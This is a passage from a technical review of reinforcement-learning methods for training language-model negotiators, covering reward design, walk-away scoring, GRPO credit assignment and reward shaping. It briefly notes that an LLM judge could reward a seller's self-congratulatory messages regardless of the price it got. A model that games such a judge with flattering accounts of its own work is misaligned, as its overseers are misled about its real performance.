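Better-placed offers could produce the same curves. A buyer that opens very low and refuses to move will deadlock, but one that opens just as low may avoid this by making large early concessions. The trained buyer's second offer was two and a half times its first. o3 bargained this way as a seller in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, and the buyer could have learned a similar pattern after iteration 30 without improving its arguments.

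Liu and colleagues also point out that negotiations became longer in the fourth phase, which is consistent with the buyer patiently wearing the seller down. But some of the extra length probably came from scenarios where no deal was possible, so persuasion could not have worked. Their appendix shows that negotiations stayed longer in those scenarios, while the number of turns in scenarios where a deal was possible peaked around iteration 20 and later settled at a lower level.

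To test this directly, the researchers could keep the trained buyer's usual offers, replace its sentences with a neutral phrase and see whether the seller still lowered its price as much. They could also pair the messages from iteration 60 with the offers from iteration 15. Liu and colleagues report neither experiment.

The nearest evidence comes from models with no such training. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts, in which the two sides settle a quantity and a payment. In one set of negotiations, the models could exchange only numerical offers. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, this restriction raised the buyer's share of the surplus from 41.9% to 51.3%, but with Google's mid-sized and flagship Gemini models, it moved the split towards the seller. Messages can therefore hurt the side that uses them,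 so it is risky to assume that the trained buyer's messages lowered its prices. The results of Liu and colleagues establish that the buyer learned where to open and how to concede. It is plausible that it also learned to persuade, but this is untested.

### The practice seller and others

On the 128 test products, training raised the buyer's reward from 0.013 to 0.766. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, scored 0.402, the highest of the other models tested. Its deal rate was almost identical to the trained buyer's, so the difference came from price. GPT-5.4 won 44% of the surplus in its completed deals and the trained buyer won 84%. Several models had deal rates of about 92%, which is probably close to the maximum, since some products have a cost above the buyer's budget.

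The trained buyer had not seen the products in this test before, but it had negotiated with the seller model about 30,000 times during training. GPT-5.4 had never negotiated with that seller. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with GPT-5.4 as the seller. They also gave the original seller three hostile personas, each created by adding a paragraph to its instructions that told it to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly every offer. Each cell below gives the buyer's average reward and its deal rate.

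| Seller | Trained buyer | Same buyer before training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice seller | 0.766, 92.0% | 0.013, 73.4% | 0.402, 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408, 75.0% | -0.274, 60.5% | 0.182, 91.4% |
| Begging | 0.695, 76.6% | -0.017, 59.4% | 0.380, 89.3% |
| Insulting | 0.499, 73.2% | -0.158, 35.4% | 0.227, 63.7% |
| Unyielding | 0.117, 40.0% | -0.369, 0.8% | 0.026, 6.6% |

The trained buyer had the highest reward in every row. Its reward fell by almost half with GPT-5.4 as the seller, but GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by more than half, so much of the drop may reflect a tougher seller. The trained buyer closed far fewer deals with this seller than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer, but it still earned a higher reward because its deals were much cheaper. That tradeoff is sensible under this reward but might not suit someone who needs the product.

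One of the published figures for the GPT-5.4 seller can't be right as labelled. The paper reports both a reward and a "bargained ratio" of 0.408 for the trained buyer, and it defines the ratio as the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals. But a quarter of these negotiations ended without a deal and scored zero, so a share of 0.408 in the rest would produce a reward of only 0.306.

The appendix repeats both numbers, with identical standard errors, and doesn't explain the match, but it does list how often each model exceeded its budget. In three other rows, the reward equals the ratio minus that rate, to within 0.0005. This would happen if the researchers averaged the ratio over all negotiations and counted failures as zero. In that case, the reward of 0.408 is correct, and the trained buyer's share in completed deals was about 54%, compared with 20% for GPT-5.4. If the ratio is correct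 as defined, the rewards should instead be about 0.31 and 0.17, and the trained buyer still leads.

A smaller problem is that the main text and the appendix give different results for GPT-5.4 against the hostile personas. Its reward as a buyer against the insulting seller is 0.126 in the main text and 0.227 in the appendix. The table above uses the appendix, which also reports deal rates and standard errors. By the appendix's figures, the trained buyer earned a little over twice as much as GPT-5.4 from the insulting seller, compared with about four times as much by the main text's. The personas are also a limited test of new opponents, because they use the same model the buyer practised against.

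### One seller and several buyers

In a follow-up published in July 2026, Liu and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model as a seller facing three buyers for the same item, a common situation on online marketplaces. The model could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it could not bargain fully with all of them. Each message it used to find out who would pay most left one fewer for negotiating a higher price.

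The three buyers were frozen copies of the model from the April study. Their budgets were 40% to 55%, 65% to 80%, and 100% to 115% of the list price, and their order changed at random. The environment made all three open at between 25% and 30% of the list price, so that their first offers revealed almost nothing about their budgets. The seller then chose one buyer to answer each turn. Buyers could not see each other's conversations.

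The researchers changed the reward for this task. With *L* as the list price, a deal at or above cost earned

$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{P - C}{L - C}\right)$$

No deal still scored 0, and a price below cost or an invalid message scored -1. The choice of buyer matters because the denominator no longer depends on the buyer's budget. For example, one stroller organizer has a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. A buyer with a budget of $25.83 can pay at most $7.08 above cost, so the seller can score at most 0.44. If the reward had been the share of the surplus available with that buyer, a sale at $25.83 would have scored 1, and the seller would have had no reason to look for a buyer with a larger budget.

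Over 72 training steps, the seller learned first to avoid prices below its cost. About a quarter of its early negotiations ended at such a price, but almost none did by step 12. Up to step 30, it mainly learned to close more deals. Its deal rate rose from 46% to 62%, while it contacted slightly fewer buyers and sold at little more than cost. Its prices rose only after that. Its average score per deal went from about 0.15 to 0.68, and the share of its deals made with the richest buyer rose from 56% to 97%.

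Liu and colleagues then tested the seller on new products, first with the three-buyer setup and then with five buyers and nine messages. In the five-buyer test, budgets could range from 40% to 115% of the list price, and buyers chose their own opening offers.

| Seller | Three buyers: reward | Deal rate | Deals with richest buyer | Five buyers: reward | Deal rate | Deals with richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
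| Trained | 0.580 | 82.8% | 99.5% | 0.540 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Before training | -0.151 | 35.5% | 57.1% | 0.059 | 73.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.123 | 68.0% | 38.2% | 0.400 | 95.1% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.1, without reasoning | 0.046 | 65.3% | 42.9% | 0.241 | 91.8% | 69.1% |

Contacting more buyers did not ensure a sale to the richest one. With three buyers, GPT-5.1 with reasoning contacted 2.94 on average but made most of its deals with someone other than the richest. The trained seller contacted 2.47 on average and almost never sold to anyone else.

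Liu and colleagues credit this accuracy to "diagnostic probes", messages designed to reveal a buyer's budget, but the example they print fits a simpler explanation, that the seller held out for a high price. The trained seller asked for the full $34.99 every time, in messages such as "I cannot go below $34.99", until one buyer came up to $32.50. Its reward was 0.85. The middle buyer's budget could never exceed 80% of the list price, or $27.99, so a seller that held out for more than that would sell to the richest buyer or to nobody, without having to work out from the conversation who was rich. The trained seller's messages also contain hardly any argument, which again suggests that its accuracy came mostly from firm offers.

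Luck also contributed to the trained seller's result. It began with the buyer that had made the highest opening offer, $10.45, and that buyer happened to be the richest. The untrained seller followed the same rule, but in its negotiation the highest opening offer came from the second-richest buyer. It never contacted the other two, one of whom could have paid $40.11, and it sold for $19.00, 25 cents above cost. The trained seller, however, tried all three buyers before returning to the one that had raised its offer.

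With five buyers, several could often afford a high price, so holding firm no longer singled out the richest, and the trained seller's accuracy dropped to 70.7%. GPT-5.1 without reasoning came close, at 69.1%, while contacting only 1.11 buyers on average, because the highest opening offer now came from the richest buyer 64% of the time. The trained seller still did better on price, scoring 0.77 in completed deals compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.1 with reasoning, but it gave up about a quarter of the deals that GPT-5.1 would have closed. All five buyers came from the same training run as the buyer the seller had practised against, so the test changed budgets and opening offers more than the kind of opponent.

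## Scoring walk-aways, broken limits and the other side's gains

When Liu and colleagues trained a buyer to haggle, an offer above its budget scored -1 and walking away scored 0. Bergemann and colleagues used a reward that did not distinguish between the two. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters in the simulator they had built for their tournament. They call the training a pilot study, and its results are harder to interpret than the paper suggests.

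### Zero for a loss

The training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce transcripts of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, negotiating against itself. In the second, they negotiated against GPT-4.1, playing buyer or seller at random, and GRPO reinforced the better of eight attempts at each scenario. The reward in the second stage was

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{execution}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{surplus}}$$

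The format score is the fraction of the model's messages that contain a properly written block of code, and the execution score is the fraction of those blocks that run. The consistency score starts at 1. It drops by half if the model accepts an offer worse than one it rejected earlier, and by half if it proposes terms worse than those its counterpart already rejected. The surplus score is the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal or the deal breaks the model's own limit. The maximum total is 2.5, and a model can earn 1.5 of that without getting a good price. The format and execution scores give the model something to learn from early in training, when successful negotiations are rare.

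The laptop seller needs at least $1,100, but the buyer can pay at most $850. If the seller writes valid code throughout, it scores 1.5 whether it quits or sells for $850 at a $250 loss, because the consistency score compares offers with each other and not with the seller's limit. The model therefore learns nothing about when to quit from scenarios like this one, while it keeps learning to close from scenarios where a deal is possible.

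Bergemann and colleagues tested each model before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. At each stage, the model negotiated against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which had not been an opponent in training. The table covers 400 scenarios in which a deal was possible, and the surplus shares include only completed deals.

| Model and role | Counterpart | Deal rate: before, fine-tuned, reinforced | Surplus share: before, fine-tuned, reinforced |
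|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 70.0%, 86.3%, 69.8% | 22.4%, 40.8%, 20.4% |
| 8B buyer | o3-mini | 66.8%, 79.3%, 69.5% | 11.2%, 36.1%, 11.6% |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 80.0%, 70.3%, 78.3% | 32.5%, 60.6%, 31.7% |
| 8B seller | o3-mini | 70.3%, 56.5%, 68.5% | 24.8%, 64.8%, 26.1% |
| 14B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 97.3%, 71.8%, 95.5% | 23.3%, 44.8%, 22.0% |
| 14B buyer | o3-mini | 95.3%, 64.3%, 93.5% | 13.0%, 36.8%, 13.0% |
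| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3%, 49.3%, 99.0% | 39.4%, 58.0%, 40.2% |
| 14B seller | o3-mini | 94.5%, 41.0%, 95.5% | 33.2%, 61.0%, 37.8% |

Fine-tuning raised the surplus share in every row, roughly doubling it in most, but it cut the deal rate in six of the eight. The 14B seller went from closing nearly every deal to closing fewer than half. Reinforcement learning restored those deal rates and wiped out almost all of the gain in surplus. The 8B buyer is the exception, since fine-tuning raised its deal rate and reinforcement learning lowered it again. (The paper's main text gives lower starting deal rates for this buyer, 53.5% and 57.0%, but the increases it reports match only the appendix figures used here.)

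In another 400 scenarios, no deal could suit both sides. The untrained 8B seller sold at a loss in 4% of these, whether it faced GPT-4.1 or o3-mini. Fine-tuning cut the rate to 0.5% against GPT-4.1 and 0.25% against o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, it rose to 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini. The 14B seller's rate never exceeded 0.25%.

Bergemann and colleagues argue that because the models could earn surplus points only by closing a deal, reinforcement learning pushed them to agree even at worse prices and, for the 8B seller, beyond its own limit. This fits the 14B seller, whose average surplus score against GPT-4.1 (roughly its deal rate multiplied by its surplus share) rose from about 0.29 after fine-tuning to 0.40 after reinforcement learning. But by the same calculation, the score fell from 0.32 to 0.21 for the 14B buyer, from 0.43 to 0.25 for the 8B seller and from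 0.35 to 0.14 for the 8B buyer. A bias towards closing deals can't explain these falls, because training was supposed to raise the score.

Better format, execution or consistency scores might have outweighed the loss. A technical fault, such as loading the wrong starting model, is also possible. Of the 16 deal rates and surplus shares measured after reinforcement learning, 15 are within three points of the untrained model's. According to the appendix, the models spent the first 20 steps of reinforcement learning mastering the tools, and their rate of broken limits then fell from above 30% to below 5%. Yet the fine-tuned models from which this stage supposedly started broke their limits in at most 1.25% of test negotiations. Researchers would need to rule out such a fault before treating this experiment as evidence about rewards. The flaw in the reward itself is certain because it follows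 from the formula.

Bergemann and colleagues propose a penalty for deals made at a loss, and a staged reward under which the model learns to respect its limit first and to gain surplus later. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the penalty. It describes a seller that faced three buyers and scored -1 for going below cost. The seller learned to respect its limit before it learned to close more deals or raise its prices, so a single fixed reward produced the order that the staged one would impose. However, the model and task differed from those of Bergemann and colleagues, and nobody has published a repeat of their experiment with a penalty for losses.

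### What no deal is worth

Scoring a walk-away at zero is correct if the party's alternative to a deal is worth nothing. The model's average reward then tracks what its owner gains. But the alternative is often worth something. Negotiators call a party's best alternative its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for language models in negotiation, defines the BATNA's value as the most the party could get from any of its outside options.

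Suppose a shop's model is selling a lamp that loses the shop money if it sells for less than $100. One buyer can pay at most $90, so no profitable sale is possible. A second can pay at most $104 and offers $101. The table shows the score, in dollars of profit, for selling and for not selling under four rewards.

| Reward | First buyer: sell at $90, or no deal | What the model learns | Second buyer: sell at $101, or no deal | What the model learns |
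|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal scores 0, and so do losses | 0 or 0 | Nothing | 1 or 0 | Sell |
| No deal scores 0, losses count | -10 or 0 | Walk away | 1 or 0 | Sell |
| No deal scores -30 | -10 or -30 | Sell at a loss | 1 or -30 | Sell |
| No deal scores 3, because another customer has offered $103 | -10 or 3 | Walk away | 1 or 3 | Hold out for more than $103, or walk away |

With the other customer waiting, the shop's real limit is $103. A developer can get the same result by raising the limit to $103, scoring a negotiation that ends without a deal as zero, and counting any sale below the limit as a loss. *PieArena* adds that a party that would do equally well with or without a deal may prefer to walk away, because a deal can bring risk, effort and damage to its reputation. A developer could reflect this by subtracting a small amount from the reward for every deal.

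The score for no deal also affects how hard the model bargains when a profitable sale is possible. Suppose the seller can ask the second buyer for $103, with an even chance of agreement, or for $101, with a 90% chance. If failing to reach a deal scores $0, asking for $103 averages $1.50 and asking for $101 averages $0.90, so training favors the higher price. If it scores -$30, the averages are -$13.50 and -$2.10, so training favors the lower price.

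Tabacof and Joglekar use a penalty of this kind to train sellers on contracts with 7 to 10 terms. Their reward is

$$r = \left\{\begin{array}{ll} \tilde U & \text{if the two sides agree} \\ -0.3 & \text{if they do not} \end{array}\right\} - 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{bad}}}{n_{\text{turns}}} - 0.05\,\frac{\max(0,\; n - 9)}{3}$$

$\tilde U$ is the contract's value to the seller, from 0 for the worst feasible contract to 1 for the best. The second term penalizes turns the program can't read, and the third penalizes negotiations that last more than 9 of the 12 possible rounds. A contract worth 0.60 that takes all 12 rounds, with one unreadable turn out of the seller's 12, scores about 0.55.

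Every feasible contract scores at least -0.1, so any of them scores higher than no deal. Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that their seller has no outside option. This scoring suits parties that must reach an agreement, such as departments of the same company, but it would teach a seller with other customers to sign contracts it should refuse. The penalty has a mild effect on more ordinary bargaining. A seller that could settle for a contract worth 0.5 should hold out for one worth 0.7 only if its chance of getting it is at least 80%, compared with 71% if no deal scored zero. Since they fixed the penalty before training and never varied it, their results don't show how much it mattered.

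Jiang and colleagues give the model an outside option in one of their games, but the reward uses it only as a cutoff. A deal is worth up to 100 points, and the reward is its points divided by 50 if it meets the cutoff and 0 if it doesn't. Reaching no deal also scores 0. With a cutoff of 40, a deal worth 39 scores 0 and a deal worth 40 scores 0.8, though both are worth about as much as walking away.

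This cutoff can also make the model too willing to settle. Suppose it can accept 40 points now or hold out for an even chance of 65. If the negotiation fails, the party still has its alternative, worth 40, so holding out is worth 52.5 on average. But holding out earns an average reward of only 0.65, while accepting earns 0.8, so training favors accepting. Scoring no deal at 0.8 would correct this.

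### Four rewards and four deals

A developer might also want a model to count what the other side gains, for example if both sides are customers of the same marketplace. Suppose a supplier and a customer are negotiating payment and delivery. Prompt payment is worth 4 points to the supplier and 1 to the customer, while late payment is worth 1 to the supplier and 5 to the customer. Standard delivery is worth 4 to the supplier and 0 to the customer, while rush delivery is worth 1 to the supplier and 8 to the customer. Without a deal, both get nothing.

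| Deal | Supplier | Customer | Sum | Product | Supplier's points minus half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt payment, standard delivery | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Prompt payment, rush delivery | 5 | 9 | 14 | 45 | 3 |
| Late payment, standard delivery | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Late payment, rush delivery | 2 | 13 | 15 | 26 | -3.5 |

A model that represents the supplier and maximizes only the supplier's points will aim for prompt payment and standard delivery, which leaves the customer with 1 point. Tabacof and Joglekar's experiments show a similar pattern. At one of the learning rates they tried, the buyers' losses were 88% and 93% of what their two largest sellers gained. A model trained this way can also be exploited. If the customer refuses everything except late payment and rush delivery, accepting still earns the supplier 2 points, which is better than nothing.

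Maximizing the sum of both sides' points selects late payment and rush delivery, because the customer cares more about both issues. The supplier gets 2 points out of 15. A customer can exploit a model trained this way by exaggerating how much it wants things. The sum is also of little use when the two sides are negotiating only a price, because the price doesn't affect the total surplus. The model learns to reach agreement but not what price to ask for.

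Maximizing the product selects prompt payment and rush delivery, at 5 points to 9. This deal is the Nash bargaining solution, which *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) describes as the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without agreement. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so maximizing it favors deals that benefit both sides. If a seller's limit is $60 and a buyer's is $100, the solution is a price of $80, where each side gains $20. The solution must also leave neither side worse off than without agreement. A developer has to program that condition separately, because two losses multiplied together make a positive number.

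A customer can't change which deal has the highest product by claiming that everything matters to it ten times as much, since this multiplies every product by ten. But it can by inventing a good alternative. If it claims to have another offer worth 8 points, its apparent gain from rush delivery is 1 point with prompt payment and 5 with late payment. The products become 5 and 10, both deals with standard delivery are ruled out, and the model switches to rush delivery with late payment, which gives the customer 13 points.

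The last column subtracts half the difference between the two scores as a penalty for unfairness. Its highest reward goes to late payment with standard delivery, which gives each side 5 points. But prompt payment with rush delivery would give the supplier the same 5 points and the customer 4 more. The penalty therefore favors a deal that leaves the customer worse off without helping the supplier. If the penalty applied only when the supplier was ahead, the two deals would tie. A customer can exploit this kind of reward by understating its gains. If it claims that rush delivery is worth only 4 points to it, prompt payment with rush delivery looks like an equal split.

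A simulator can compute the sum, product or gap because it assigned both sides their values. A company that trains on conversations with real customers would have to estimate those customers' values from what they say, and customers who understood the system could distort the estimate.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) concludes that no training reward can reliably produce fair and individually rational deals, and that a separate mechanism should enforce these constraints when the model is in use. Its evidence is mixed, since changing the training restored nearly equal outcomes in one of the studies it cites. The recommendation is sound for price limits, because a program only has to compare two numbers. In the three-buyer experiment, Liu and colleagues' simulator blocked any bid above a practice buyer's budget and made the buyer try again. Fairness is much harder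 to enforce this way, because the program would need to know what the deal is worth to the other side.

### Selfish and prosocial agents

Researchers compared selfish and shared rewards well before they trained large models to negotiate. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained small neural networks on a version of the books-and-hats game, with peppers, cherries and strawberries as the items. The networks started without any human language. Depending on the experiment, they could see each other's proposed splits, send strings of symbols with no fixed meaning, do both, or not communicate at all. The reward had the general form

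$$R = \alpha R_A + \beta R_B$$

where $R_A$ is the agent's own score and $R_B$ its partner's. Selfish agents had α = 1 and β = 0. Prosocial agents had both set to 1, so they maximized the sum.

Prosocial pairs achieved 99% of the highest possible total when they could exchange only symbols. Selfish pairs achieved 75%, about the same as the 77% they achieved without communicating. The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, probably because an agent has no reason to pay attention to a partner that would gain by misleading it. In prosocial pairs, one agent's messages revealed its values and the other worked out the split. A separate program could identify those values from the messages with 81% accuracy, compared with 20% for a guess made without the messages. But prosocial pairs also achieved 95% without communicating, so most of their advantage over selfish pairs came from the shared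 reward.

Cao and colleagues then trained one selfish agent in a community of ten that included either one or five prosocial agents, and tested it against the prosocial ones. When it could tell which agent it was facing, it scored between 95% and 100% of the maximum possible. The communication results may not apply to large language models, which start out knowing a language and many cooperative habits. The exploitation result is more likely to apply to them, because an agent that values its partner's points as much as its own will hand over anything the partner values more. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games would make selfish agents' messages more trustworthy, since a partner could punish a broken promise.

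### When a program can't compute the result

Some agreements have no obvious scoring formula. For example, two neighbors might settle a noise dispute with an apology and a promise to move a piano. A developer can have a language model read such an agreement and rate how well it meets each side's goals, as in SOTOPIA's role-played social situations.

A judge can also understand terms that a program misses. In Tabacof and Joglekar's tests, the program recognized only the exact name of each term. If a seller entered "delivery_day" in a contract where the program expected "delivery", the entry stayed in the contract but didn't count towards the score. For all but one of the sellers tested, 27% to 44% of deals included at least one such entry. A language model would have little trouble seeing that the two names mean the same thing.

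The drawback is that plausible messages can earn points again, as they do in imitation training. A seller that writes "I pushed hard and got us an excellent price" may score higher than one that gets the same price without comment.

Liu and colleagues argue that human ratings have a similar bias, because raters tend to prefer agreeable, superficially helpful language over good strategy. They base this claim on earlier research. They compare their seller with untrained and general-purpose models, not with one trained on ratings, so the size of the bias's effect in negotiation is unknown. A judge trained on such ratings could have the same bias. A developer could reduce this risk by showing the judge only the final terms and each side's goals, and by using a program to score whatever it can.

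Rewarding each message separately would also require a judge or a rule about good concessions. Tabacof and Joglekar decided against it because either would build in a strategy that the model is supposed to discover. For example, a judge might well have marked down the cologne buyer's opening offer of $10 as unreasonable, even though the buyer went on to get a very good price.

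## From one final score to changes in the model

When nobody scores the individual messages, the training algorithm has to determine from the final result which of them helped, a problem called credit assignment. A negotiation in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator can run to thousands of tokens before there is a score. The usual algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares whole negotiations that began in the same way rather than evaluating each message separately.

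### Four attempts at one deal

Suppose a buyer has a budget of $50, the seller's cost is $30 and the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus. GRPO then works as follows:

1. The program runs several negotiations from the same scenario, with the same product, limits and counterpart. Bergemann and colleagues run eight, but four are enough for an example. They turn out differently because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities.
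2. The program scores each attempt and computes the group's mean and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread.
3. It subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. It assigns that advantage to every token the model wrote in the attempt.
5. It adjusts the model so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one become less likely.

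| Attempt | What the buyer did | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opened at $25, rose slowly and bought at $36 | 0.7 | 1.57 |
| B | Opened at $25, then jumped to $44, which the seller accepted | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| C | Opened at $10 and refused to move until its turns ran out | 0 | -0.87 |
| D | Opened at $25, got the seller down to $38, then quit | 0 | -0.87 |

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.287, so attempt A's advantage is 0.45 / 0.287. In symbols, the update increases

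$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *G* is the number of attempts, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in attempt *i* and $A_i$ is its advantage. The ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping limits how far one batch of negotiations can move the model. With ε at 0.2, the value that Conchello Vendrell and colleagues use, a token from attempt A that had a probability of 10% gets no further push once it reaches 12%. A token from attempt C gets no further push once it falls from 10% to 8%. The last term is the KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the word probabilities of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Its strength is β.

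The transcript also contains the seller's messages. The buyer reads these as context, but the program masks them out of the loss, because otherwise a high score would also train the buyer to produce the seller's half of the conversation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, for example, sum the loss only over tokens that the trained agent generated. Bergemann and colleagues avoid a similar side effect when a negotiation exceeds the available memory. They end it with a padding token that the model never normally writes, because penalizing a real token, such as a full stop, would gradually teach the model to avoid it in long conversations.

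If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about negotiating from that group. This happens whether all four fail or all four get an equally good price. When the scores are nearly tied, dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. With scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the best attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7, slightly more than attempt A got for scoring 0.7 higher than two failed negotiations.

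### Good openings in failed negotiations

Attempt D started well. Its opening offer was the same as attempt A's, and it had brought the seller down to $38 before it quit. But the opening offer and quitting both get an advantage of -0.87, so the update makes both less likely. In attempt B, the jump to $44 gets a small positive advantage, although attempt A shows that the seller would have taken $8 less.

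Comparing each attempt with the others corrects some of this. Three attempts opened at $25, and their advantages average 0.29, while the one that opened at $10 got -0.87. Training on the group therefore makes opening at $25 more likely overall, which is right for this seller. Quitting at $38 appears only in attempt D, so nothing offsets its negative advantage. The remaining errors average out only over many attempts, as with the 2017 method, and longer negotiations require more attempts.

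Bergemann and colleagues' formula divides by the length of each negotiation, so each token in a failed negotiation is penalized half as much if the negotiation is twice as long. Piche and colleagues instead divide by the number of trained tokens in the whole batch, so a token's weight does not depend on the length of its own negotiation.

### Dividing up the credit

The most direct remedy is to reward each turn, which is easy if the game pays out as it goes along. Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game that Piche and colleagues designed, has ten rounds with a payoff after each. They credit a turn with the payoffs from that round onwards, discounted slightly for each round of delay, and subtract the average for the same round in the other attempts:

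$$A_t^{(k)} = G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k}G_t^{(m)}, \qquad G_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the payoff in round $t'$, and *K* is the number of attempts. Suppose an agent lies in the first of three rounds and gets 10 points, but its partner discovers the lie and gives it nothing afterwards. In the other attempts, the agent gets 5 points per round. Ignoring the discount, the agent gets 10 points in total when it lies and 15 in the other attempts, so the lie's advantage is -5 even though it brought more points in the first round. The later turns get no credit for the 10 points because they did not contribute to them.

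Haggling over one price produces no reward until the end. A developer who wanted earlier rewards would have to invent them, such as a point for every dollar the seller comes down. But a buyer could then score well by getting the seller to start from a higher price.

Conchello Vendrell and colleagues estimate how much a single turn contributed to the outcome without designing a separate reward for it. Their training program, GameTalk, plays a conversation up to some turn, copies it eight times and lets the model reply separately in each copy. All eight conversations continue to the end, but the update trains the model only on the replies written at that turn. The copies are identical before that turn, so earlier mistakes can't affect the comparison, but later moves still can. The program also has to finish eight conversations to evaluate one turn.

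Another option is a learned value function, a second network that predicts the final score from the conversation so far. If its prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after the buyer's opening and falls to 0.1 after a later message, the opening gets a credit of 0.2 and the later message gets -0.5. This would solve attempt D's problem, but only if the predictions were accurate. Piche and colleagues avoid value functions because earlier work found them unstable or ineffective in training language models. Sampling several continuations from every turn would replace the predictions with real outcomes, but they consider this too much computation.

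They instead make the attempts easier to compare by using a shared random seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random events. In Trust-and-Split, the cards that determine the value of the coins change every round, so without a shared seed an attempt might score well just because it drew good cards. The shared seed gives all attempts in a group the same sequence of cards. In tests with three training runs per condition, removing this grouping reduced the average payoff in Trust-and-Split from 41.3 to 27.0, which is close to what purely greedy agents get. It made little difference in a version of the game without messages or private values, where the payoff fell from 111.4 to 108.3. A shared seed doesn't control the counterpart's replies, which usually also involve chance.

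Extreme scores cause another problem, which Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) address in *Used Car Salesbots?* by replacing scores with ranks. They trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over groceries, running 16 attempts per scenario. Suppose that in attempt D the buyer had typed $450 instead of $45, and the seller had accepted. Its surplus share would be -20, and the four advantages would become 0.62, 0.57, 0.54 and -1.73. The excellent deal would have barely more advantage than no deal. Ranking the attempts from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, -0.45 and -1.34, however large the error.

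Ranks also discard information, because a deal that beats another by one cent gets the same extra credit as one that beats it by $10. Using ranks helped modestly in the experiment. GRPO lowered the price of completed deals by 45% of the surplus with ranks and 37% without. The buyer's overall gain, counting failed negotiations as zero, was 34% of the surplus with ranks and 32% without. Clipping the reward, as Liu and colleagues did for their buyer, is a simpler way to deal with extreme scores.

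### Rewarding tactics

A developer can also reward behavior that seems likely to help, which researchers call reward shaping. In a negotiation, this could include asking questions, making small concessions or predicting the other side's next move. These rewards give the model feedback sooner, but they build in a strategy, which is why Tabacof and Joglekar avoided them. The model may also learn to use the rewarded tactics even when they lead to worse deals.

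Conchello Vendrell and colleagues tested two such rewards in rock-paper-scissors, with a conversation before each game. They forbade the trained model to play paper and didn't tell its opponent, so the model had to gain an advantage through talking. One extra reward was for accurately predicting the opponent's move, and the other was for leverage, which is the best average score that any move could get against the opponent's current intentions. With 2 points for a win and 1 for a draw, leverage in the ordinary game is 1 if the opponent is equally likely to play each move and 2 if it is certain to play paper. The leverage reward therefore encourages the model to talk its opponent into a predictable move.

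| Reward | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.3% | 33.6% | 49.1% |
| Game result only | 41.7% | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| Game result and prediction | 21.2% | 35.3% | 43.5% |
| Game result and leverage | 56.1% | 28.1% | 15.8% |
| Game result, leverage and natural language | 56.9% | 26.1% | 17.1% |

Rewarding the model for predicting its opponent halved the win rate compared with training on the result alone. The leverage reward raised the win rate, but it led to terse, unnatural messages. In one example from the paper, the model says only "rock". The researchers then added a bonus for messages that a language model judged natural, which fixed the wording with little effect on the results.

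So shaping can help, but its effects are hard to predict from how sensible the rewarded tactic sounds. The leverage reward also requires the opponent's move probabilities, which the researchers got by querying the opponent's model. A developer can do this with a simulated counterpart but not with a customer.

### GRPO, DPO and STaR

GameTalk also provides a rare comparison of update rules on the same conversation games. Besides GRPO, Conchello Vendrell and colleagues tested DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) and STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). DPO takes pairs of replies and makes the one with the better outcome more likely relative to the other. If the four attempts above were replies from the same fork, they would give DPO five usable pairs, since C and D are tied. DPO uses only which reply in a pair scored higher, not by how much. STaR keeps the highest-scoring conversations and trains the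 model to reproduce its own part in them, so the model learns nothing directly from failures.

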